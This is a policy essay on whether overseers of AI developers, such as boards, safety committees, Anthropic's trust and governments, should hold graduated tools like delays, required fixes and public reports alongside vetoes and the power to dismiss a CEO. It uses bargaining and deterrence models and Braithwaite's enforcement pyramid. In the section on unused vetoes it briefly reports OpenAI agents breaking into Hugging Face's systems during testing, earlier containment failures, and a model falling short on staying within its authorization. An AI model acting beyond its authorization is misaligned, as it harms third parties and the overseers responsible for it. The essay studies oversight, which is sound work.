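# Why overseers of AI developers rarely use all-or-nothing powers, and whether graduated tools work better

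## What overseers of AI developers can do, and the claim to be tested

The companies that build the most capable AI models answer to people other than their own managers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each have several overseers, meaning people or bodies that have formal power over a developer's decisions but do not run it. Managers make most decisions about new models, and overseers matter when someone has to refuse what the managers want. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal safety group. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that at Anthropic the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on risk assessments and release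 plans.

### Four kinds of overseer and two drastic powers

The most familiar overseer is the company board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Some boards hand safety questions to a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has four members and the authority to halt a model's release, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.

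Anthropic has added a trust, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it, and who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. They choose four of the seven directors, by Stokel-Walker's count. So the trust mostly acts indirectly, by choosing directors who could dismiss a chief executive. It has a direct say in one situation. Sharma writes that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

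Governments also oversee AI developers, using several kinds of legal authority. California's attorney general supervises charities, including the one that controls OpenAI, so he negotiated the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025) with the company when it restructured. The federal government has used export controls. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Mythos model and a companion model offline under an emergency directive, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic has since told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* (Stanciuc, 2026).

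Dismissing a chief executive and blocking a model stand out among these powers. Both are all-or-nothing powers, meaning that overseers can use them fully or not at all. Blocking a model is also a veto, an all-or-nothing power to stop a proposed decision. Dismissing a chief executive instead leaves the decision to a successor.

*The Battle of the Board* (2023), which Mowshowitz published within a week of the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, makes the bluntest complaint about all-or-nothing powers. The board, he wrote, "only has one move": it can fire the chief executive or not fire him. Firing is disruptive and expensive. A chief executive who knows this can make his removal more damaging or bet that the board will not dare. In the same passage, Mowshowitz also observed that boards often use the power to dismiss as leverage to control major decisions without firing anyone.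 This is in tension with his complaint, because it means that a power can be effective even when it isn't used.

Readers of the post immediately disputed it. One found it strange that a boss who disagrees with an employee should have to choose between firing him immediately and letting him do as he likes. Another asked why the directors had not filled the board's vacant seats with allies. The reply was that no half measure would have stopped a chief executive who was set on controlling the board. None of these people had been in the room, and they were relying on press reports a few days old, so their exchange settles nothing about OpenAI. But they were arguing about the right questions, which are whether the board had any milder options and whether those would have worked.

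### Tools between advice and a veto

Graduated tools are the powers that lie between advice and an all-or-nothing power, ordered by severity. Four of them recur in proposals and in existing rules:

- A conditional approval is permission that holds only while the developer meets stated conditions. California's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on several conditions, one of which was that OpenAI had left no material facts out of what it told him.
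- A required fix is a binding order to correct a named fault by a deadline. The same memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board and not on the board of the business it controls. (OpenAI accepted this as a term of a deal, so it is a mild specimen.)
- A delay is a binding postponement, either for a fixed time or until the model passes a stated test. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the company's safety committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the developer has dealt with safety concerns.
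- A public report is a finding that the overseer may publish without the developer's consent. A committee that posted its own assessment of a model on launch day would be using this tool. The annual report that OpenAI owes the public under the memorandum is something else, because the company writes it.

The tools on this list overlap. A delay with no stated test becomes a veto if the committee is never satisfied. Requests are also hard to classify. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. A request is formally only advice, but this one came after the administration had forced Anthropic's models offline that same month, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. A threat is credible if the developer expects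 the overseer to carry it out when a warning is ignored. Escalation means moving to a more severe tool after a milder one has failed, and much of a mild tool's force may come from the expectation of escalation.

### Who pays for a blocked release

The cost of use is what the overseer and those it answers for lose when the overseer uses a power. Blocking a release causes losses for at least five parties.

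When a launch is delayed, customers lose something they were counting on. Sharma describes a delay that comes after the company has promised delivery and reserved computing capacity. Staff also have targets that depend on the launch, and he wants finance chiefs to work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect pay as well as cash.

The loss to investors is easier to put in figures. In the filing summarized in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, because its customers pay mostly by usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. One set of computing contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, or roughly $9.3 billion over ninety days. That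 sum overstates what a blocked release would cost, since older models would keep earning money on the same machines. It is also small compared with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand. On these numbers, Anthropic could afford a three-month pause, and investors would mainly be giving up growth. That may not reassure them much, since Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

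Rivals can keep working when one developer stops. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' models, which suggests that customers notice quickly when a developer falls behind. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone. A rival's progress makes a block more damaging and also less beneficial, because the public gains little from keeping one dangerous model off the market if an equally dangerous one is sold elsewhere.

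Finally, using a drastic power can damage the overseer's own standing. The best-known evidence is the OpenAI board's firing of Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, he returned within days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft's chief executive reportedly began planning Altman's reinstatement at once, and the investor Vinod Khosla publicly attacked the directors' beliefs (Fortune, 2023). This is a single episode, and it may be a poor guide to what would happen to an overseer that blocked a model, because blocking a release leaves the chief executive in his job and gives employees much less reason to protest.

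Lawyers can try to stop directors from weighing some of these costs. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Directors may find that hard to do. Many of them sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

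### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument for graduated tools is usually made in one breath. It contains three claims:

1. Overseers seldom use drastic powers.
2. The cost of use is the reason.
3. Overseers would use lesser tools if they had them, and developers would change their conduct as a result.

We can say that overseers rarely use a power only if we know how often they had the chance to use it. Two blocked models could be many or few, depending on whether a committee reviewed five models or two hundred. Also, not everyone considers rare use a fault. In the enforcement pyramid, an influential theory of regulation by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, regulators are supposed to use the most severe sanction least.

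The claim that overseers rarely use all-or-nothing powers because the losses would be too great leaves open whose losses count. If a committee weighs a model's danger against the full loss to customers, staff and everyone else, finds the danger smaller, and allows the release, the expected losses explain its decision, and there is nothing wrong with that decision. The claim identifies a problem when an overseer's private losses, such as a seat, a reputation or some friendships, lead to the wrong decision, or when the harm from a veto is so plainly out of proportion to the fault that the developer can ignore the threat. A typical example is a fault that would take two weeks to repair. Few directors would dismiss a chief executive over it, and requiring a fix would be a suitable response.

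The policy advice depends on the claim that overseers will use lesser tools often and that using them will lead to better results. Evidence of frequent use supports only the first part of that claim. A committee might issue required fixes every month to a developer that files them away and changes nothing. It might also impose a mild condition when it should have blocked the model, in which case the new tool has made things worse.

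### Why an unused veto is hard to interpret

Suppose that a committee has reviewed twenty models and blocked none. There are three ways to read its record.

A committee may leave its veto unused for one of three reasons. It may have seen faults that deserved a block but let the models through because the consequences of blocking them seemed too severe. The developer, fearing a block, may have repaired or withdrawn bad models before the committee had to vote. Or the models may have been safe enough that any sensible committee would have passed them. The argument for graduated tools depends on the first reason. If the second applies, the veto is working very well, and replacing it with milder tools could do harm.

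Recent events at OpenAI show how little an outsider can infer about a veto's influence. In August 2026 the company slowed work on its Astra model until it had better safeguards, as its own safety framework required, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The next month it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said had fallen short on staying within its authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company did not cite an order from an overseer in either case. Its managers may have expected the safety committee to block the models, but they may equally have feared lawsuits and angry customers, or reached the same view as the committee on their own. Only the first would count as compliance out of fear of the veto, and to establish it, one would have to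 know that OpenAI would have released the models if no veto had existed.

It can be hard to establish even whether a veto has been used. In 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted or altered a release, citing confidentiality. A partial answer emerged only through a lawsuit. In testimony quoted by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter mentioned two formal requests for delay.

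Better evidence would come from the overseer's papers and from changes in its powers. The three readings predict different things.

| Reading of the unused veto | What the papers would show | If the veto became cheaper to use | If the overseer lost the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too costly | The overseer records a serious fault and approves the model anyway | More blocks, or a more careful developer | Conduct stays the same |
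| The developer complies out of fear | The developer repairs or withdraws models before the vote because it expects to lose | Little change | Conduct gets worse |
| Nothing deserved blocking | Neither the overseer nor independent testers find a serious fault | Little change | Conduct stays the same |

The loss of a veto is the clearest test of whether developers feared it, since they should become less careful only if it had been restraining them. This test cannot distinguish a veto that was too damaging to use from one that was never needed. That requires the overseer's records, especially of any case in which it wrote down a serious objection and then backed down. All three explanations may also apply to a single committee at different times, if it passed some safe models, scared the developer into fixing others, and backed down over one.

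A later accident does not by itself show that an overseer was reluctant to use its powers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some kind of oversight had obviously failed, but the break-in happened during testing, before there was any release to block. Not For Private Gain adds that the public does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models. If it had not, its failure to act on them does not show reluctance.

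Overseers may also defer for reasons that have little to do with the size of the sanction. They may owe their seats to the people they oversee. Stokel-Walker notes, for example, that Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees. Overseers may also lack expertise. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of directors at companies in general say that their boards know too little about AI. Others may fear personal liability. A director who defers for one of these reasons will probably be as slow to order a fix as to impose a larger sanction.

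## Models of a threat that costs the overseer too much to carry out

A safety committee of independent experts who want only to keep the public's losses as low as possible would have none of those weaknesses. It would still let some dangerous models through if blocking them were its only tool. An example shows why, using invented numbers in whatever unit the committee uses to compare losses.

A model awaiting release may cause harm of 5,000. Blocking it removes the risk but causes losses of 1,000, counting what customers and staff lose and the damage to the committee's own standing. The committee ignores the developer's profits, as OpenAI's directors must when they decide safety questions. If the probability of harm is p, the committee expects to lose 5,000p by allowing the release and 1,000 by blocking it, so it blocks only when p is above 20%. It allows the release of a model with a 10%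 chance of causing the harm, and on these figures that is the right decision.

Now suppose the committee can also order a delay, which costs 50 and halves the risk because the developer uses the time for repairs. The expected loss with a delay is 50 + 2,500p. That is less than 5,000p whenever p is above 2%, so even a small risk justifies a delay. A block is better than a delay only when 1,000 is less than 50 + 2,500p, which is when p is above 38%.

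| Probability of harm | Expected loss: release | Expected loss: delay | Expected loss: block | Choice if it can only block | Choice if it can also delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 75 | 1,000 | Release | Release |
| 10% | 500 | 300 | 1,000 | Release | Delay |
| 30% | 1,500 | 800 | 1,000 | Block | Delay |
| 50% | 2,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | Block | Block |

With the new tool, the committee acts between 2% and 20%, where it used to do nothing. This is what advocates of graduated tools hope for. Between 20% and 38%, it delays models that it used to block, a change called the displacement effect.

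### When displacement is a loss

By the committee's own figures, replacing a block with a delay is a gain. At a risk of 30%, the expected loss is 800 with a delay, compared with a loss of 1,000 from a block. The public can be worse off only if at least one of those figures is wrong.

The committee might be counting costs that the public has no reason to care about. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 is the members' fear of losing their seats, so a block costs the public only 400. The public would then want a block for any risk above 14%. When the committee delays a 30% model instead of blocking it, the public's expected loss rises from 400 to 800. But the delay helps with models below 20%, all of which the committee would otherwise have released. If risks are spread evenly within each range, the delay lowers the public's expected loss by an average of 225 per model in the lower range and raises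 it by an average of 375 per model in the upper one. The delay is therefore worth having if the committee sees more than five models in the lower range for every three in the upper, but nobody knows the real ratio for AI models.

The committee may also overestimate how much a delay reduces the risk. If the developer spends the time on marketing and the risk falls by only a tenth, delaying a model with a 30% chance of causing harm leaves an expected loss of 1,400, well above the cost of a block. The committee might take years to notice its mistake, because most such models don't cause any harm.

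The most serious problem with the example is that it treats the risk as fixed, when the developer can change it. Suppose the developer could spend 300 to reduce a 30% risk to 1%. A block would cost it 1,500 in profits, and a delay would cost it 40. If the committee can only block, the developer makes the repair because it knows the committee would block a model with a 30% risk. If the committee can also delay, the developer expects a delay and skips the repair, because it would rather lose 40 than spend 300. The public's expected loss rises from 50 to 800, even though the committee always makes the best choice available to it at the time.

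Military strategists had recognized this problem by 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a readiness to fight limited wars could weaken the threat of massive retaliation, because it left the threatening country with a lesser evil to choose. The argument works only where the larger threat was believable to begin with. When the risk is 10%, the developer knows the committee would never block, so it skips the repair whether or not the committee can delay. The problem at 30% arises because the developer loses so little from a delay. If it lost 400 instead of 40, it would make the repair in both cases.

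### What the developer has to offer

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) set out the standard model of a bargain in which one side proposes and the other can only accept or refuse. In the model, a school board or public agency proposes a local budget, and voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. The agency wants to spend as much as possible and knows what voters want, so it asks for the largest budget that at least half of them consider no worse than the fall-back.

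The agency can get a larger budget when the fall-back is worse for voters. If a "no" vote means closing the schools, parents will vote for a much larger budget than they want. Romer and Rosenthal also use the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. In their model, though, the department can build a more extravagant bridge when the old one is more decrepit. They also find that most voters may be better off if the agency can levy some tax without asking them, since the fall-back is then no longer zero.

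Suppose a single veto holder wants a policy of 3, the policy will be 0 if she refuses, and she dislikes overshooting as much as undershooting. A proposer who wants the policy as high as possible will offer 6, which is just as bad for her as 0. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the general result that a proposer who knows the veto holder's ideal policy proposes twice that amount, which leaves her no better off than if she had refused.

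An overseer of an AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose the developer chooses a level of safety effort from 0 to 10, and the overseer loses 10 minus that level if it approves the release. If the overseer would lose 9 by refusing, the developer only needs to offer an effort of 1, because the overseer then loses 9 either way. If the overseer would lose 3 by refusing, the developer must offer 7. In both cases, the overseer ends up no better off than if it had refused.

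The overseer also never refuses in either case, because the developer works out the least it has to offer to get approval and offers that. An outsider would see no refusals whether the overseer was getting an effort of 1 or of 7. A reform that made refusing less damaging to the overseer could therefore greatly improve safety even if the overseer still never refused.

A refusal that does the overseer little harm works only if it hurts the developer more than the effort would. If the developer loses 1 for each unit of effort and 5 from a refusal, it will accept refusal rather than make an effort of 7. The overseer still limits its own loss to 3, but it gets a refused model and no safety work. A useful tool therefore hurts the developer a lot and the overseer little. A public report of a serious fault might qualify, since it costs little to publish and could drive customers away. So might a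 short delay just before a major launch.

The overseer's loss from using a tool has to include the harm that remains afterward. A stern letter takes almost no work to write, but if the developer then releases the model with no safety effort at all, the overseer loses the full 10.

In the 1970s Congress was considering "zero-base" bills, under which federal programs would need new authority at least every five years. The sponsors wanted to eliminate waste. Drawing on their model, Romer and Rosenthal warned that the threat of a zero budget might instead help the agency if Congress could not bear to lose its program. A charter creates much the same problem if it lets an overseer respond to a bad AI model only by shutting down the company.

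### What the simple bargain leaves out

The model has one proposal, one vote and complete certainty. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged these simplifications and proposed a test in Oregon, where the amount that a school district could levy without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a small base in 1916 should spend more today, other things being equal. Rosenthal conceded in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Later theorists have relaxed its assumptions one at a time, and some of their results are quite different from the original ones.

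The lesson about refusals that cause the overseer little harm may not hold if the developer can keep coming back to a divided board. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of proposals to a group of voters, with each vote setting the default for the next. When the voters' preferences meet a condition that holds in many realistic settings, the proposer gets its favorite outcome whatever the initial default. A developer facing directors with different priorities might do something similar by assembling a new majority for each step. This is harder to do with a lone trustee who has a veto, because she can keep the default in place by refusing each proposal.

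Overseers do better when the developer can't tell what they would refuse. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who is unsure which proposals would be vetoed and can offer a menu of options. The veto holder can gain a good deal by keeping her preferences private. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that when bargaining goes on over many rounds, she also has a reason to turn down proposals she prefers to the fall-back, because the proposer may respond with something she likes even more. She therefore does use her veto, even on acceptable proposals. A committee that never refuses anything may be losing this advantage.

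The overseer may also be unable to judge a proposal. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable policies and puts one forward. The responder can only sometimes evaluate the proposal. When she can't, she has to worry that the proposer picked a policy that suits him at her expense. In the paper's main example, there are eight policies and she can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides in about 84% of cases, but she accepts only about 17% of the offers she can't evaluate. Overall, 34% of proposals pass.

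The responder in the cherry-picking model refuses too often, whereas AI overseers supposedly refuse too little. I think the difference lies mostly in the consequences of refusal. In the cherry-picking model, a refusal leaves both sides where they started, but blocking an AI model may set off a fight with staff, customers and investors. If reformers made refusal less disruptive for a committee that couldn't understand a safety report, it might start to refuse good models out of suspicion. The developer would then have reason to want a better-informed committee, since both sides in the cherry-picking model can gain when the responder can evaluate proposals more often.

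### Penalties too heavy to impose

Criminal courts apply a threshold similar to the committee's. Economists who model law enforcement used to assume that a government could set the size of a fine independently of the chance of imposing it. Under that assumption, it may be best to inspect rarely and impose the maximum fine for every offense, because inspecting more often costs money and raising fines doesn't.

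Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, objected that the chance of conviction depends on the size of the penalty. Courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, and how much doubt they consider reasonable depends on the penalty, so higher penalties make conviction less likely. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offense may therefore encourage crime, and fines should rise with the seriousness of the offense.

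An example with invented numbers shows how this works, and why the word "may" matters. Suppose a juror counts a wrongful acquittal as a loss of 1 and a wrongful conviction as a loss equal to the penalty. To convict, she must be more than 50% sure of guilt if the penalty is 1, 75% if it is 3, and 90% if it is 9. If every degree of certainty is equally common, she convicts in 50%, 25% and 10% of cases.

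In this model, the average penalty (the penalty multiplied by the conviction rate) still rises with severity, from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. For severity to backfire, the conviction rate has to fall proportionally faster than the penalty rises. That would happen if the juror's dread of a wrongful conviction grew with the square of the penalty. At a penalty of 3, she would then convict in only 10% of cases, and the average penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Evidence that severe sanctions go unused therefore doesn't establish that they fail to deter. Experiments are needed to find out how jurors actually behave.

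Andreoni's reasoning only partly fits an AI overseer. Jurors hesitate because the defendant might be innocent, and better evidence would resolve that doubt. An overseer may hesitate even when a developer openly admits a fault, because a block would hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and better evidence would not change that. A director, unlike a juror, also has to go on working with the people she has just punished.

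Criminal law has partly adapted to the problem. Teichman (2018) describes offenses that in effect let courts convict on weaker proof but carry lighter punishments to make up for the greater risk of error. Overall, the penalty is roughly proportional to the probability of guilt. The committee in the first example does much the same when it delays models that are too risky to release but not risky enough to block.

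### Why a costly threat may still work

In the models so far, the overseer decides whether to carry out the threat only when the time comes. Schelling mainly studied what someone can do beforehand, and much of his work counts against the case for graduated tools.

A threat that works is never carried out, so the threatener never suffers the harm that carrying it out would bring. Schelling's example was that a successful strike may be one that never takes place. He did not consider a threat too large merely because it was out of proportion to the offense, only if its size made people stop believing it. Prison for overstaying a parking meter would be more than is needed, but if it stopped people overstaying, nobody would go to prison. In *The Art of Commitment*, he called it a paradox of deterrence that the harm to the threatener need not matter much, as long as the other side believes him.

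That proviso matters because the cost of refusing can decide the outcome even if nobody ever incurs it. In the bargaining example, the overseer never refuses, but the developer still offers 1 or 7 depending on what refusal would cost the overseer. That cost determines what the developer believes the overseer would do.

Threats can also go wrong by accident. Schelling derived a formula for how this risk should affect the size of a threat, and it is easy to apply to a veto. Suppose the overseer scores 1 if the developer repairs a model, 0 for letting a bad model pass, and minus 9 for blocking one. The developer scores 0 for repairing the model, 1 for getting a bad one through, and minus 9 if blocked. There is also a 20% chance that the developer will ignore the threat however large it is, perhaps because its managers have misread the rules.

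If the overseer threatens a certain block, it scores 1 in four cases out of five and minus 9 in the fifth. Its average is minus 1, which is worse than the 0 it would score by making no threat. If it instead threatens to block with a probability of 11%, it still deters an attentive developer, because any probability above 10% makes defiance worse for the developer than compliance. When the threat fails, the overseer usually does not have to block, so its average score rises to about 0.6. Any probability between 10% and 44% gives the overseer a better average than making no threat.

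No committee will decide by public lottery whether to carry out a threat. But Schelling pointed out that the probability in this kind of case can also represent the size of the penalty, so a small sanction imposed for certain has the same effect as a small chance of a large one. A graduated tool can therefore divide an all-or-nothing threat directly, as randomizing would do through probability. It may also work better, because a lottery reduces both sides' expected losses in the same proportion, while a well-chosen smaller sanction can reduce the overseer's loss by a larger proportion than the developer's.

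He gave a practical example from foreign aid. Cutting off all aid to a government that misuses it is so painful for both sides that the recipient may not take the threat seriously. A threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse is easier to believe, and carrying it out a few times will convince the recipient. Small penalties also work better when the misconduct itself comes in small steps. A developer that wants to avoid a block can widen access to a model a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a crisis. An overseer with only a veto then has no good moment to use it. Being able to attach a condition to each step avoids this problem.

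### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's other answer was to give up some control over whether the threat is carried out. If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water," the other won't believe him. But she may row if he starts rocking the boat, because it could then tip over without anyone deciding to tip it. Schelling argued that limited war similarly put pressure on an opponent partly through the risk that it would grow into a general war that neither side wanted.

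An overseer that publishes a serious finding about a model risks setting off events it doesn't control. Customers may leave, employees may resign, or a state attorney general may open an inquiry. The developer can't rely on the overseer's reluctance to cause these things, because the overseer has no power to stop them.

Threatening a developer with a danger the overseer shares is risky, because the threat works only if the danger is real. In Schelling's example, a person rocks a boat to make the other passenger row. He wants to create just enough danger to do that, but he can easily misjudge how much is enough. The aftermath of Altman's firing in 2023 showed how quickly people can lose control of events they start, though OpenAI's directors were not making this kind of threat. For the same reason, a public report is a milder tool than a veto only if people react mildly to it.

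### Reputation and binding oneself in advance

An overseer that expects to review many models can justify a costly block by its effect on later models. In the earlier example, blocking the model with a 10% risk costs 1,000 and releasing it carries an expected loss of 500, so the block leaves the public 500 worse off if we count only that model. If the block convinces the developer to bring every later model down to a 1% risk before review, the expected loss from releasing each one falls from 500 to 50. That saves the public 450 per model, so two later models more than make up for the 500 lost.

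Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company has to protect its reputation for future accidents. A government agency that oversees several developers is rather like the insurer. A company's own safety committee is closer to the motorist, because it deals with only one developer and its members may not be there for the next model, particularly if they lose their seats after blocking the first. A committee that keeps its objections confidential, as OpenAI's has tended to do, can also build a reputation only among the managers who hear them.

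The reputation argument doesn't clearly favor the veto, either. Overseers can also build a reputation by imposing small sanctions, which do them less harm than a veto would. Schelling advised breaking a large threat into a series of small ones so that the threatener could show on the first few occasions that he meant it.

The strongest reply to the case for graduated tools is that an overseer can make its threat credible by making it worse for itself to back down. In Schelling's example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller, who can see this, gives in.

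A committee could bind itself by publishing a rule that it will block any model that fails a named test, and by giving up the power to grant exceptions. Suppose the rule requires a block at a 10% risk. If the developer cuts the risk to 1%, the expected loss falls from 500 to 50. If it doesn't, the committee has to block the model, which causes a loss of 1,000. On these numbers, the rule is worth having if the chance that the developer will comply is above about 53%.

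Ali and colleagues find a related advantage for the responder in their cherry-picking model. If she can commit in advance, she will sometimes reject proposals that would benefit both sides, to push the proposer toward ones that are better for her. Such a rejection would look foolish to an outsider, and it is worthwhile only if everyone knows she had no choice.

Overseers can't easily bind themselves to carry out a threat. Schelling warned that once a threat has failed, both sides want a way out of it. The overseer doesn't want to bear the consequences of blocking the model, and the developer doesn't want it blocked, so they will look together for a reading of the rule under which the model passes. A rule against "unacceptable risk" makes such a reading easy to find. A rule tied to a specific score on a specific test leaves less room for interpretation, but it will also stop some harmless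 models and miss some dangerous ones that do well on the test.

The default also determines who has to act first. When a release needs the committee's positive vote, the committee can stop it by doing nothing, and the developer has to contest the delay. The committee has to start the dispute itself if the release goes ahead unless it objects. Schelling described commitment as a way of leaving the other side with the last clear chance to avoid a collision. A conditional approval that lapses automatically leaves the developer with that chance and uses a fairly small sanction, so an overseer can bind itself in advance and still use graduated tools.

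Developers can also commit themselves in advance. When a company announces a launch date, takes orders and reserves computing capacity, a refusal becomes more harmful to the company, but also to everyone the overseer is responsible for. In the bargaining example, that could raise the overseer's cost of refusal from 3 to 9, and the safety effort on offer would drop from 7 to 1. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so an overseer that waits for the finished model before stating its terms may find that the developer has already raised the overseer's cost of refusal.

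## The enforcement pyramid: theory, assumptions and critics

The developers in those models behave well only when misbehaving would hurt them more. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper he gave in 1989, the criminologist John Braithwaite noted that most scholars of regulation used to assume the same about companies in general, while most regulators believed they could talk companies into obeying the law. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and followed inspectors in several industries, and he thought both views fitted the same firms at different times. Executives want to make money, and many also want to obey the law because it is the law. Firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but one who mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of people who meant to comply.

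Braithwaite wanted a strategy that would work on both motives, and he developed it with Ian Ayres in the 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to heavier sanctions only if the firm doesn't comply. Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) lists many objections to the theory but still describes it as hugely influential worldwide.

### Tit for tat

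The theory builds on a game that the political scientist John Scholz used to describe regulation. In his example, a factory has to reduce its sulfur emissions. It can act in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm acts in good faith | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
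| Firm evades the rules | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

If a regulator and a firm meet only once, the firm saves money by evading the rules whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes more sulfur by being strict whatever the firm does. They end up with 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million.

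When the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, Scholz's solution, which Braithwaite also reached independently, is for the regulator to play tit for tat. The regulator is flexible until the firm cheats, then strict until the firm complies again. A firm that cheats for one year and then accepts its punishment saves $1 million in the first year and pays an extra $2 million in the second. The firm therefore expects to gain from cheating only if it thinks it has less than an even chance of dealing with the regulator again.

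But suppose that evading the rules on one very valuable project would save $3 million. The firm would then cheat even if it were certain to face the regulator the next year, because its punishment would still be only $2 million. The regulator needs a heavier penalty for that case.

### Persuasion first, with a severe sanction in reserve

Braithwaite's answer was the enforcement pyramid. In his example, a regulator tries persuasion first, then sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. If these steps fail, it suspends the firm's license and finally revokes it. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because regulators should use persuasion most. He expected regulators to keep the pyramid's shape, but not necessarily the same steps.

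Persuasion comes first partly because it costs less than punishment. Braithwaite wrote that an inspectorate that punished every violation would spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also leads firms to look for loopholes, and regulators then write more and more rules to close them. He thought regulators had to rely especially heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than anyone can update the rules, as it does in AI.

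Friendly inspectors also learn more. Researchers who accompanied inspectors to nursing homes in Australia and the United States found that a staff member nearly always gave the inspection team a useful tip. Inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers got little information. Likewise, if an overseer begins by threatening an AI developer, engineers may stop telling it about problems.

Braithwaite's argument against relying on a single severe sanction resembles Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI's board. If an agency can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it can't use that power after an ordinary offense, because the public would find the punishment excessive and politicians would not allow it. The station knows this, so it has little reason to comply. Colin Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid," with a large gap between warnings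 and the next available sanction. He suggests such a regime may be worse than having no formal sanctions.

A short list of sanctions can also be too mild for the worst offenses. Ayres and Braithwaite imagined five offenses of increasing seriousness and a law with only two penalties, suited to the third and fourth offenses. The regulator has no acceptable punishment for the two mildest offenses, and a firm that commits the fifth gets off lightly. Similarly, a committee that can delay a launch but can't discipline anyone would have no adequate response if managers released the model anyway.

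The theory doesn't support replacing drastic powers with mild ones. Braithwaite expected persuasion to work better the more severe the top sanction was, provided there were milder steps below it. He called a regulator with great powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun." Such a regulator has to keep its drastic powers in reserve because people who feel threatened tend to think less about what they ought to do and more about how to win.

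Braithwaite took the idea from a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, and hardly ever used them. A lawyer for a consumer group described the broadcasting regulator's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows." Braithwaite acknowledged that the survey could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so some of them may have been highly effective and others may have given up.

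Either way, these agencies complicate the case for graduated tools, because they also hardly ever used their lesser power to prosecute. If firms obeyed them anyway, a drastic power can work even when the regulator seldom uses the steps below it. If firms didn't obey, giving an overseer a lesser power doesn't ensure that it will use it. But prosecution is itself fairly severe, and the agencies might have been more willing to order a repair.

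### A real pyramid, level by level

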